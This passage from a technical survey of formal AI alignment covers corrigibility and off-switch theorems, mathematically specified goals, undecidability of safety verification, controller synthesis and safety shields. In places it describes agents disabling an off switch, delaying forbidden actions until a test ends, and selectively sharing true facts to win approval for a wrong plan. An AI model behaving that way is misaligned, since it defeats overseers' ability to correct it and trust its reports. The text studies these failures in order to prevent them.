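Some of the definitions are weaker than their names suggest. The switch counts as working if an "off" reply takes the agent to a shutdown state, but shutdown states are defined to include every state that an "off" reply leads to. Taken literally, this means the switch always works and the second utility is always zero. The agent preserves the switch only because it always waits, and waiting can't disable the switch in this game. Because the agent always waits, a person also has to approve everything it does.

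Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves this with an agent whose action is worth −2, while shutting down is worth −1. The agent asks permission, an inattentive human always grants it, and the result is −2. An agent that disables its off switch and then does something useful is beneficial but not corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human says "off" whenever shutdown has the higher expected value given what she knows, and that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

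In practice, developers would have to learn the utilities from data, and the agent would not plan perfectly. For one round, Nayebi proves that the probability of failure is at most a constant times the total error. With the example weights, the constant is about 11, so if the total error is 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 11%.

The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds, because a large enough future reward could make it worthwhile to misbehave now. To prevent this, the safety margins must exceed everything the agent could gain later. Nayebi calculates that weights alone can achieve this only if the discount factor is below 1/3 at best, and otherwise relies on clipping the rewards. His own conditions imply a limit below 0.1, because the first three weights must all be larger than the fourth, and the first must be at least 1.5 times as large. Such an agent would value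 a reward one step away at less than a tenth of the same reward now. The multi-round guarantee of a benefit is nearly empty, because its formula requires the maximum task score in every safe situation and no errors.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria across a class of environments in which the agent can increase its own reward by rewriting it. His five-part score is itself a single number, but the later theorems avoid the impossibility because their games contain no action that rewrites rewards, though a real agent might have one.

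### Goals written entirely in mathematics

Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, uses the term formal-goal alignment for giving an AI a goal that contains no human concepts for it to interpret, because an AI's concepts may change as it learns. The goal should be a mathematical expression that would lead a reasoner with unlimited computing power to act well if told to pursue it. Building a real AI that pursues the goal well enough is a separate task. Writing the expression is difficult because it has to refer to a particular person in purely mathematical terms.

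Orthogonal's best candidate is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. Before the launch, a person receives a file of data, the "question", and after a set period, perhaps a few days, she produces another file, the "answer". Both files are long enough to be practically unique, so they serve as an address. The formal goal then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Consider every computable description of the world, giving simpler ones more weight.
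2. Find the question file and the answer file in each one.
3. Replace the question with a different one, run the world forward from that moment, and read the new answer.

This defines a function that maps each question to the answer she would have written. The goal applies this function to the question of how the AI should judge its actions. In her answer, she can pass notes and new questions to another run of the same interval, so her deliberation can continue far beyond a few days. QACI therefore needs no theory of her values, only a way to find two files. But a file may appear in many places, and a strange description of the world might be simple enough to be given weight even though it contains something other than her at the file's location.

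June Ku's formal metaethics is a procedure for deriving people's values from their brains. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including human brains. For each brain, the procedure looks for a decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour well and makes the person as rational as the evidence allows. This algorithm includes the person's beliefs, her preferences and the higher-level standards by which she would revise those preferences. The procedure applies these standards to work out what she would value on reflection, then combines the results for different people. Ku wrote it as a program in a language based on set theory, so it is precise enough to run in principle, though no computer could run it on a real brain.

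Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance, and builds on her theory of learning agents. The AI looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The person who decided to launch it is one. Other things may qualify too, so a classifier has to pick out the users, for instance by their estimated intelligence. To infer a user's utility function, the AI gives each candidate U a weight of

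2^(−K(U)) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well as the user, judged by U)

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The formula favours simple goals that the user pursues with a skill that is hard to match by luck. Suppose a random policy matches her once in a thousand tries by one candidate and once in a million by another that takes five more bits to write. The second is then about 31 times as likely. A utility function that is indifferent to everything is very simple, but every random policy matches the user by that standard, so it gets no credit for skill.

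Unlike the other approaches, these proposals offer definitions rather than theorems. Nobody has proved that any of them would pick out the right person or produce values she would endorse. A search also couldn't evaluate the definitions directly, so using them would require a further proof that some feasible computation approximates them well enough.

### Leike's requirements

Leike's post *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* lists what a formal theory of alignment should handle. The four approaches do best on different items.

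| Requirement | Assistance games | Alignment test | Corrigibility | Formalised goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the person can't understand | Possible, if the inferred reward covers them | Only if her reward covers them | She still has to approve them | Left to her extended deliberation |
| Inconsistent or biased preferences | Needs a correct model of her errors | No | Doesn't need consistent values, but needs good decisions | Ku tries to correct them; PreDCA infers one utility function |
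| Many people and agents | Not in the basic game | One human reward | One overseer; new agents inherit the utilities | Ku combines people's values |
| Finding the agent in a complex system | Given in advance | Given in advance | Given in advance | Ku and PreDCA attempt it |
| Probabilistic inputs | A prior over rewards and states | Expected reward from every state | A bound on failure | A prior over worlds |

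Leike also wants the theory to handle logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of unfinished calculations), embedded agency (being part of the world one reasons about) and inner misalignment (training that produces a system with a different goal from the intended one). The first three approaches mostly assume that these problems don't arise. PreDCA addresses embedded agency most directly, because the AI has to reason about a world that contains its own program. Inner misalignment is less of a problem for a definition of acceptable behaviour than for a training method, because the verifier should reject a design with the wrong goal regardless of how it acquired that goal.

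Leike's first requirement is that researchers generally agree on the definition, and none of these comes close to meeting it. Corrigibility probably has the best chance, because people who disagree about values can still agree that an agent should accept correction.

### A fixed specification in a changing world

Spizzirri argues that any fixed specification of values will eventually fail an autonomous agent, for three reasons. What people choose doesn't determine what they ought to choose. Some values can't be measured on a common scale. And a capable AI changes the world, so the concepts in the specification stop fitting it. For example, developers might require an assistant to get a user's consent, defined as her explicit approval. If the assistant then becomes good at building emotional rapport, she may approve things she would otherwise have refused. The specification still counts this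 as consent because, when the developers wrote it, approval and free choice usually went together.

The usual remedies interfere with one another. A designer can keep several objectives to avoid putting incompatible values on one scale, but the meanings of those objectives may change too. More data on people's choices could keep the objectives current, but wouldn't show which objectives are right. Spizzirri considers fixed specifications often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and doesn't claim to have proved that every fixed specification must fail. The danger comes from closure, when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs.

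This is a serious objection to using the alignment test with frozen weights. It applies less to assistance games because the robot keeps learning, but Spizzirri points out that the robot is uncertain only about which utility function the human has. It can't represent the possibility that the human has none.

One reply is to specify a process of correction and leave the values open. The formula would then require that people can always stop and change the agent, which may remain a good requirement even as their other opinions change. Spizzirri anticipates a version of this reply and objects that somebody has to choose the procedure, people disagree about which one is right, and a fixed procedure may stop fitting a changed world. Regular updates don't fully solve the problem, because the agent optimises a fixed target between them. *The Specification Trap* instead proposes an agent whose values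 and concepts develop through continuous interaction with people. Spizzirri admits that such values might drift away from human ones, and that checking them would be at least as difficult.

For a search with a verifier, the reply is still the better option, because a verifier needs a fixed statement to check. A statement about a correction channel is also much smaller than a theory of human values, and a mistake in it is easier to notice. But the statement has to protect the quality of people's decisions as well as their access to the button, and here the consent example applies to Nayebi's agent. The agent is not allowed to lie, but it sends whichever true, low-impact message has the highest expected task score, given how the human is likely to respond. If the task score is wrong, the agent will choose which facts to share so that the human approves the wrong plan.

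## Finding out which requirements can be checked

A definition of alignment is useful to a search only if some procedure can check designs against it. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that, for many simple questions about programs, no procedure gives the correct answer for every program. How much this matters to a search depends on which programs the verifier has to judge and how long it may take.

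### The halting problem in disguise

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops, or halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. If one could, somebody could write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses the procedure to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. G would then run forever if the answer is yes and halt if it is no. Given its own text, G would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction.

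No verifier can decide, for every program, whether it meets even a simple requirement like "never open the safe". For any computation C, one can write a program that first runs C, with no outside effects, and then opens the safe. This program meets the requirement exactly when C never ends, so a verifier that could decide every case would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues published this construction in 2021, using a harmful action in place of the safe. In Großmann's summary of their result, no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether an action will cause harm.

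Rice's theorem (1953) extends the argument to every non-trivial requirement on what a program computes, meaning one that some programs meet and others fail. Suppose that a program that never answers fails the requirement and that a program q meets it. For any computation C, we can write a program that runs C, discards the result and then does whatever q does. This program meets the requirement exactly when C ends, because it then behaves like q and otherwise never answers. A general method for checking the requirement would therefore again decide whether C ends. If a program that never answers meets the requirement, the same argument works with a q that fails it.

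The theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Properties of its text, such as having at most 100 states, are easy to decide, as *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* points out. A search can use this by considering only programs whose text rules out the unwanted behaviour. For example, a program with no instruction for opening the safe can't open it.

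### Confirming violations and confirming compliance

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Tomás Pérez-Acle treats compliance and violation as separate questions. He calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every program in the set and no others, though it may run forever on programs outside the set. This is equivalent to every member having a certificate, because a procedure can try all possible certificates in turn.

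The set of computations that halt is confirmable, since one can run a computation and wait for it to halt. The set of computations that never halt is not confirmable, because if it were, one could solve the halting problem by running both confirming procedures side by side until one accepted.

Pérez-Acle studies three requirements: a prohibition (never open the safe), confidentiality (publish the same output whether the secret is 0 or 1) and responsiveness (eventually answer every request). The table describes his test programs, each built around an arbitrary computation C.

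| Requirement | Program | If C ends | If C never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Run C, then open the safe | violates | complies |
| Confidentiality | Run C, then publish the secret | violates | complies |
| Confidentiality | If the secret is 0, publish 0. If it is 1, run C first and then publish 0 | complies | violates |
| Responsiveness | On request n, run C for n steps. Answer if C hasn't ended, otherwise loop forever | violates | complies |
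| Responsiveness | On any request, run C, then answer | complies | violates |

No procedure can confirm every case in which C never ends, so none can confirm every case of a verdict in the last column. For the prohibition, that verdict is compliance, but one can still confirm a violation by running the program until it opens the safe. For confidentiality and responsiveness, compliance and violation both appear in the last column, so neither can be confirmed in every case.

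Many individual programs still have easy proofs of compliance, but others depend on open problems. One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It complies exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. He ran it for a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and saw no violation. A program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed the same kind of test at step 1,001.

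He also proves that compliance with a requirement on visible behaviour can be confirmed exactly when a finite record of what the program did can establish it and a procedure can list the records that do. He therefore advises people who need certificates for every compliant program to require visible actions, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". Such requirements are easier to check, but they leave out most of what people want from alignment, because an agent can publish the statement and then do anything.

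### What a time limit restores

Limiting a requirement to the first T steps makes it decidable, because a verifier can run the program for T steps and check whether it violates the requirement. Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier that is always right can't be much faster in the worst case. His proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the verdict is "safe", the program violates the requirement, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Any verdict that leaves the program time to act within the T steps is wrong, so a verifier that is always right needs about T steps on this program, even though the program's text grows only with the number of digits in T.

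In a simulation, he tested eight verifiers against programs written to defeat them, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran each program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, so a verifier could in principle decide every question about them. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m configurations. If it hasn't opened the safe after 2^m steps, it has repeated a configuration and will never open it. But with only 100 bits, checking this would take about 10^30 steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

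The way to be faster is to abstain. A verifier that may answer "don't know" can be both quick and sound.

### A list between what must and what may pass

Someone who screens programs for a company may have to admit some programs, have to reject others, and be free to decide on the rest. Pérez-Acle shows that a screening procedure that always reaches a verdict can meet these requirements exactly when some decidable list includes every program that must be admitted and none that must be rejected. If the procedure is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable list is enough. He gives the example of eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

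The list used in a search for an aligned agent can omit any particular design, as long as it includes at least one useful design and no misaligned ones. But a crude list may leave out every useful design. Pérez-Acle tested crude lists on every possible deterministic model with three, four or five states. The simplest list for the prohibition admits only models with no forbidden action anywhere. It covered 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The coverage of a similar list for confidentiality fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

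### 2.2 million random programs

The programs in these proofs are contrived. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% broke the prohibition, mostly within a few steps. Among the 24-instruction programs that broke it, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length.

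Tests for confidentiality made an error that running them longer didn't remove. A test of 4,096 steps wrongly rejected 5,434 compliant programs. Each publishes the same endless sequence whichever secret it receives, but at a speed that depends on the secret, so its records for two secrets always differ in length when the test stops.

Sound methods did well on small programs. Pérez-Acle went through all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Methods that give a verdict only when they have finite evidence made no mistakes. They certified 98.2% of the programs for the prohibition and, for confidentiality, 42.6% of those whose correct answer he could establish.

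He concludes that the hard cases are adversarial rather than typical. But random programs are a poor guide to what a search will return. If the forbidden action helps a design score well and the test is short, the search will favour designs that wait until the test is over to take it. A proof also covers the time after the test.

### Machines that always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo et al., 2025) proposes to avoid undecidability by building AI systems only from operations that always halt and have been proved aligned. According to Pérez-Acle, these machines take inputs of fixed length, which makes exact evaluation possible.

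Halting is easier to preserve than alignment when operations are combined. If two operations halt, running one after the other also halts, and so does repeating either a fixed number of times. But a program that reads a secret and then publishes a number may leak the secret, even though reading it publishes nothing and publishing an unrelated number is harmless. The builders would have to prove that every permitted way of combining operations preserves the alignment requirement. They couldn't check every possible input instead, because even a 100-bit input has about 10^30 possible values.

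Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the problem. He relies on a theorem Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, that no procedure can list exactly those statements of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") that are true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them.

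The proof again starts from the halting problem. If a machine halts, its run fits in a finite table that shows the contents of every memory cell at every step. One can write a statement that describes such a table, and some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when the machine halts. The statement's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

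Gumbau infers that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations, but he grants that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed structure. That largely answers his objection, because a search for aligned designs only has to verify a design in the world model it is using. The ten-step machine has 1,024 plans, and a theorem about all finite structures doesn't make any of them harder to check.

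A claim about infinitely many finite cases can also have a short proof. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting routine works on lists of every length by showing that it works on the empty list and that if it works for one length, it works for the next. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that finds a proof for every true claim of this kind, but people can still prove many of them.

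Gumbau adds that checking even one structure can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input. He says that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. But that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, so a procedure slower than polynomial but faster than exponential could still exist.

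### When the machine rewrites itself

Gumbau's other reason for wanting a universal guarantee is that an advanced AI may rewrite itself, so nobody knows in advance which machine will need checking. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into a successor. For certain rules, he proves that no procedure can decide for every program whether it and its successor agree on a property, in the sense that both have it or both lack it. The proof has these conditions:

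- a program that never answers lacks the property, and so does its successor
- what the successor does depends only on what the original does, and not on how somebody wrote it
- at least one program that has the property gets a successor that lacks it

Under these conditions, agreement with one's successor is itself a non-trivial property of behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau concludes from this that, even if people know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether its successor will be, unless the system has stopped changing what it does. This doesn't follow. In his own example, the property is "answers every input", and the rule produces successors that answer at most one input, the number 0. If a program has the property, its successor never does, so the answer is always no. The only undecidable part is whether an arbitrary program has the property.

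The theorem also assumes a rule that ruins at least one good program, whereas a designer would look for a rule that ruins none. Suppose a program answers every request with its version number, and each successor's number is one higher. The program's behavior changes with every rewrite, yet it is easy to prove that the answer will never be negative.

Gumbau also argues against having one AI supervise another. He says a supervisor that can understand a general AI must itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. A weaker supervisor can examine only some of the AI's behaviour and will miss violations elsewhere. These objections may hold for a supervisor that judges from observed behaviour. But a verifier that checks a proof doesn't have to predict the AI's behaviour by itself. The proof can start from the program's text and cover infinitely many inputs, as the proof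 for the sorting routine does.

### The cost of agreeing on the objectives

A verifier needs a specification, and people have to agree on one. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a lower bound on the communication needed to reach agreement. In its model, N agents, some human and some artificial, discuss M objectives. They start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages until, for each objective, any two agents' estimates differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Even though the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the number of bits they exchange in the worst case grows at least in proportion to M · N² · log(1/ε).

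The proof in an earlier version, Nayebi (2025), adds up a minimum of log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits for every pair of agents and every objective. With 1,000 agents, 100 objectives, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, each pair needs about 5.5 bits per objective. There are 499,500 pairs, so the total is about 274 million bits, or 34 megabytes.

That is a small amount of data. The sum may even overstate the amount needed, because one message that everybody hears could help many pairs at once. The bound becomes impractically large when there are vastly more objectives, such as one for every possible state of a complex world.

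Nayebi proves a stronger bound for a narrower class of protocols, in which each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared starting belief. The communication required then also grows with the number of states on which an objective depends. An objective that depends on 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states. He also gives an algorithm that always reaches agreement, but his upper bound on the number of messages includes a term in N⁷, where N is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents, N⁷ is 10²¹.

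These difficulties are a reason to keep the specification short, as Nayebi does with his five-part corrigibility score, but they don't affect how hard it is to check a design once the specification exists.

### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verification becomes intractable just as AI systems become capable enough to need it. He makes four assumptions:

- a capable type of system can implement any yes-or-no rule on a large finite set of inputs
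- a system counts as safe only if no possible input leads to a catastrophe
- a higher error rate never means a lower risk
- as systems become more capable, the error rate that society will tolerate approaches zero

His main hardness result is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Given a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables, one can build a policy that acts safely exactly when its input makes the formula true. The policy is then perfectly safe exactly when all 2^n inputs make the formula true. A single input that makes the formula false proves the policy unsafe, but every known method of proving that none exists takes exponential time on some formulas.

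Yao extends the result to systems that may make some errors, provided the permitted error rate is below the smallest possible nonzero rate. If all inputs are equally likely, that smallest rate is 1/2^n, so the extension still allows no errors. With 100 variables, the smallest rate is about 10^−30, far below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't apply to a tolerance of one in a billion. Yao claims that this tolerance falls in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system, but his condition implies the reverse. About three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the agent will meet.

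He also claims that, for a common type of neural network, the set of robustly safe policies has measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would have no chance of giving a safe policy. He argues in a proof sketch that a small change to the weights can always make a safe network unsafe. This is true only at the edge of the safe set. Suppose an output above 1 is harmful, and a network's outputs stay near 0 on all permitted inputs. Any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves it safe, so networks like it fill a positive volume.

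Yao's own experiment doesn't support the claim either. He sampled 50,000 random linear policies, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. These policies are simpler than the ones in the theorem and the standard is looser, but random sampling easily found policies that were safe by that standard.

Yao expects the objection that worst cases are rare in practice, and answers that a capable, misaligned agent will look for them. That is a good reason to require safety on every input. But his hardness theorem concerns the worst case over policies, and the people running the search choose the policy. An agent can't lengthen a short proof about its design by looking for dangerous inputs. Model checking of linear temporal logic formulas against finite models is PSPACE-complete, as Großmann notes, and probably harder in the worst case than any problem in coNP. Yet Yao acknowledges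 that engineers have used model checking successfully for decades.

### What the theorems leave open

The undecidability and hardness results apply to a verifier that must judge every program it receives. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau also cites, is another reason some safe programs have no proof of safety. A search can skip such a program if another program does the same job and has a proof.

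Such a program always exists when the requirement prohibits a recognisable action. Any program that never opens the safe can be given a guard that would stop it just before any attempt to do so. The guard never has to act, so the guarded program behaves like the original. The guarded program also has a short proof of safety, even if nobody can prove that the original is safe. With a guard, the Goldbach program is provably safe today, whether or not the conjecture is true.

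Confidentiality can be enforced similarly, by running the program with a blank value in place of the secret. The program can't leak a secret it never receives, and if it was already compliant, its public output stays the same.

For any sound verifier of responsiveness, some program answers every request but has no certified equivalent. Suppose the verifier certifies only programs that answer every request with a number, and a procedure lists the certified programs. A new program can respond to request n by finding the answer that the nth program on the list gives to request n and adding 1. The new program answers every request, but it differs from each listed program on at least one request, so no certified program does the same job. A deadline avoids the problem. If the program has no answer after a fixed number of steps, it gives a default answer, though a longer wait might have produced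 a better one.

The guard must be able to recognise the forbidden action. Pérez-Acle points out that his forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm. Many harmful actions look ordinary when the agent takes them and cause damage only later. A guard against those actions needs a world model that predicts their consequences, and its proof is only as reliable as those predictions.

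## Deriving a design from a requirement in a finite model

A search over unrestricted programs may never end, but if the world model is finite, a procedure can often compute a design that meets the requirement or prove that none exists. Computer scientists call this *synthesis*. It builds the design automatically from the specification, so the design is correct by construction. The ten-step machine is small enough to solve completely.

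### Solving the ten-step machine

A plan with k fast steps avoids harm with probability 0.98^k × 0.999^(10−k), regardless of the order of the steps.

| Fast steps | Number of plans | Chance of harm | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00% | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.88% | 11 |
| 2 | 45 | 4.73% | 12 |
| 3 | 120 | 6.54% | 13 |
| 5 | 252 | 10.06% | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 18.29% | 20 |

If the assumed rates of harm are right, the plans with at most two fast steps meet the 5% limit. There are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of them, and the best have two fast steps and a planned output of 12 units.

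A search can find this answer without checking all 1,024 plans. In counterexample-guided synthesis, the search learns something from each failure that rules out more than the failed candidate. Here it can use the fact that replacing a careful step with a fast one always raises the chance of harm. If a plan fails, every plan with at least as many fast steps fails too. The search might run like this:

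1. The proposer offers a plan with five fast steps. The verifier calculates a 10.06% chance of harm and rejects it. This removes all 638 plans with five or more fast steps.
2. The proposer offers a plan with two fast steps, and the verifier accepts it. The search keeps this plan and drops the other 55 plans with two or fewer, because none has a larger output.
3. The proposer offers a plan with three fast steps. The verifier rejects it, which removes the remaining 330 plans, all with three or four fast steps.

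After only three checks, no plans are left, so the accepted plan is the best one. If each failure removed only the failed plan, the search could fail 968 times before its first success. A mistaken rule for removing plans could make the search miss good plans, but the verifier would still reject any bad ones.

The counterexample is often a particular behaviour of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a water tank whose level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litres flow out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. Suppose the proposer suggests opening the valve only when the level is at or below 97 litres. The verifier returns a counterexample in which the valve opens at 97 litres, 2 litres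 flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the tank overflows. Any new proposal must prevent overflow under the same three seconds of flow, which rules out every limit of 94 litres or more.

### Using the whole allowance

The best fixed plan for the ten-step machine leaves a little of the 5% allowance unused. A design that picks its plan at random can use all of it. If it picks a three-fast-step plan with probability q and a two-fast-step plan otherwise, the total chance of harm is 6.54q + 4.73(1 − q) percent. This equals 5% when q is about 0.15, which gives an average planned output of 12.15 units.

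A more extreme mixture chooses the all-fast plan 23% of the time and the all-careful plan otherwise. It also gives a 5% chance of harm, but raises the average planned output to 12.3 units. This works because each extra fast step adds slightly less to the chance of harm than the one before, since it matters only if no harm has happened yet. In almost a quarter of runs, though, people near the machine would face an 18% chance of harm. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to apply the limit to each plan separately.

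The general form of this problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*, which combines a reward with a constraint. Linear programming can solve it. For the ten-step machine, the unknowns can be the probabilities of the 1,024 plans, and with a single limit, some optimal solution uses at most two plans. Larger models have too many policies to list, so the unknowns are instead the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and equations keep these numbers consistent with the transition probabilities. A model with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 such unknowns, compared with 10^1,000 policies that assign a fixed action to each state.

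### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based designs aim for a target value or range instead of the largest output, so they don't have to use up the risk allowance. If the ten-step machine has to produce 11 or 12 units, 55 of the 56 conforming plans qualify. The designer can choose a plan with only one fast step, which has a 2.88% chance of harm.

One such algorithm makes the expected total equal a chosen target in any finite model without cycles:

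1. Work backwards from the end to find the lowest and highest expected totals achievable from each state and after each action.
2. In each state, choose an action that can achieve the target, or randomise between one that falls short and one that overshoots so that the average is right.
3. When the state changes, set a new target at the same relative position within the new state's range.

For example, suppose an agent wants three apples on average. A bus gets it to the market two thirds of the time, and otherwise the agent comes home with nothing. At the market it can buy three or six apples, so taking the bus gives an expected total between 2 and 4, and the target of 3 is the midpoint of that range. If the agent reaches the market, it therefore aims for the midpoint there, 4.5, by buying three or six apples with equal probability. The overall average is then 2/3 × 4.5 = 3.

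If the model is correct, the algorithm succeeds for every target between the lowest and highest totals achievable from the start. The agent could also walk to the market, which always works, and buy exactly three apples. Since both designs meet the target, the designer can use a second criterion to choose between them, such as low variability or a small impact on the surroundings.

That second criterion is essential because a target removes the incentive to maximise but doesn't exclude extreme actions. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet the target by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

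### A game against the environment

These calculations require known probabilities. If they are unknown, or if the requirement has to hold whatever happens, synthesis can treat the environment as an opponent. The idea comes from a problem that the logician Alonzo Church posed in 1957. The task is to build, from a given logical formula, a circuit that responds to an endless stream of inputs so that the inputs and outputs together always satisfy the formula. Each output can depend only on the inputs received so far.

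Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, describes how Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by turning it into a game. In each round, the environment chooses an input and the system chooses an output. The system wins if the whole sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the formula. A strategy that wins against every input sequence is a correct design, and it needs only finite memory.

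The game is easiest to solve for a safety property:

1. Mark every state in which the bad thing has happened.
2. Mark every state where some input leaves the system with no output that avoids a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

The system can stay safe forever from any unmarked state. In the water tank, the procedure marks the state just after the valve opens at 95 litres, several seconds before any overflow. The procedure's running time is proportional to the size of the game.

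Deriving a design from a general formula of linear temporal logic is much harder. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) gives a method that first converts the formula into an automaton that recognises the acceptable runs. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. It may also allow several moves for the same input, while the game needs exactly one result for each pair of choices, and removing this ambiguity can cause a second exponential increase. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 could lead to about 1,000 states and then to about 10^308. The problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm that solves it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Checking a finished design against the same formula needs only polynomial memory.

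*Bounded synthesis* reduces the computation needed by searching only for small designs. But if the system consists of two independent processes that receive different inputs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a correct pair of designs exists.

### A fragment with a polynomial cost

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, avoid the doubly exponential cost by restricting the form of the specification. Their fragment is called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, and its main part is

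(always eventually p₁ and … and always eventually pₘ) implies (always eventually q₁ and … and always eventually qₙ)

Each p is an assumption about the environment, and each q is a guarantee the system must provide. Users can add starting conditions and rules about which states may follow which. For example, a rule for a lift is that it can move only one floor at a time. The guarantee for each floor is that, infinitely often, either nobody is calling from that floor or the lift is there, so no call waits forever.

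If the model has N states, the algorithm takes on the order of m · n · N² steps, each of which processes a whole set of states at once. The resulting design heads for a state where the first guarantee, q₁, is true, then for one where q₂ is true, and so on, starting again after qₙ. It may instead remain forever among states where one of the assumptions is false, because the implication is then true whether or not the guarantees are met.

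As a realistic test, Bloem and colleagues synthesised the controller that decides which device may use a standard communication bus on a chip. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The ten-device circuit was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, but the specification was short and readable enough for the help desk at ARM, the company behind the bus standard, to find errors in an early version. Accepting a larger circuit in exchange for a readable specification may make sense for alignment, because people need to understand and agree on the specification more than the circuit.

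### Shields for learning agents

Synthesis can produce a *shield* instead of a whole agent. A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions and leaves other decisions to a learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues build their shield from only the safety part of the specification and a rough finite model of the environment. Combining the two gives a safety game, which has 602 states for the water tank. The shield allows only actions that keep the game in states from which the system can still win. In the tank, it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and forces the valve open when the level gets too low. The agent is otherwise free to learn how to heat the water cheaply.

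A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement works even with a policy that no longer learns, but the agent may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the rough model, that action would have a nonzero chance of causing a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

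The rough model can omit a lot of detail, but it has to allow for everything the real environment may do. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield then permits every action. A cautious designer would add a safe default for that case, since that is probably when the restrictions are most needed.

Later shields use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automatically generates a model of a small grid world and computes a shield before training begins. In a world with a slippery floor, the tool calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever falling into lava. In another, an opponent chases the agent, and the shield assumes the worst possible opponent. Users set the risk threshold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that extends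 shielding to agents that see only part of the state and to groups of agents. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) applies the safety game to environments whose workings are hidden.

A threshold on each action doesn't necessarily limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a shield for the ten-step machine allows a fast step whenever careful work afterwards would keep the future chance of harm below 5%. One fast step followed by nine careful ones has a 2.88% chance of harm, so the shield allows the first fast step. It allows every later fast step for the same reason, so the all-fast plan passes with an 18.29% chance of harm. To keep the risk of the whole run below 5%, the shield has to track the risk the agent has already taken.

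### Learning a goal without a model

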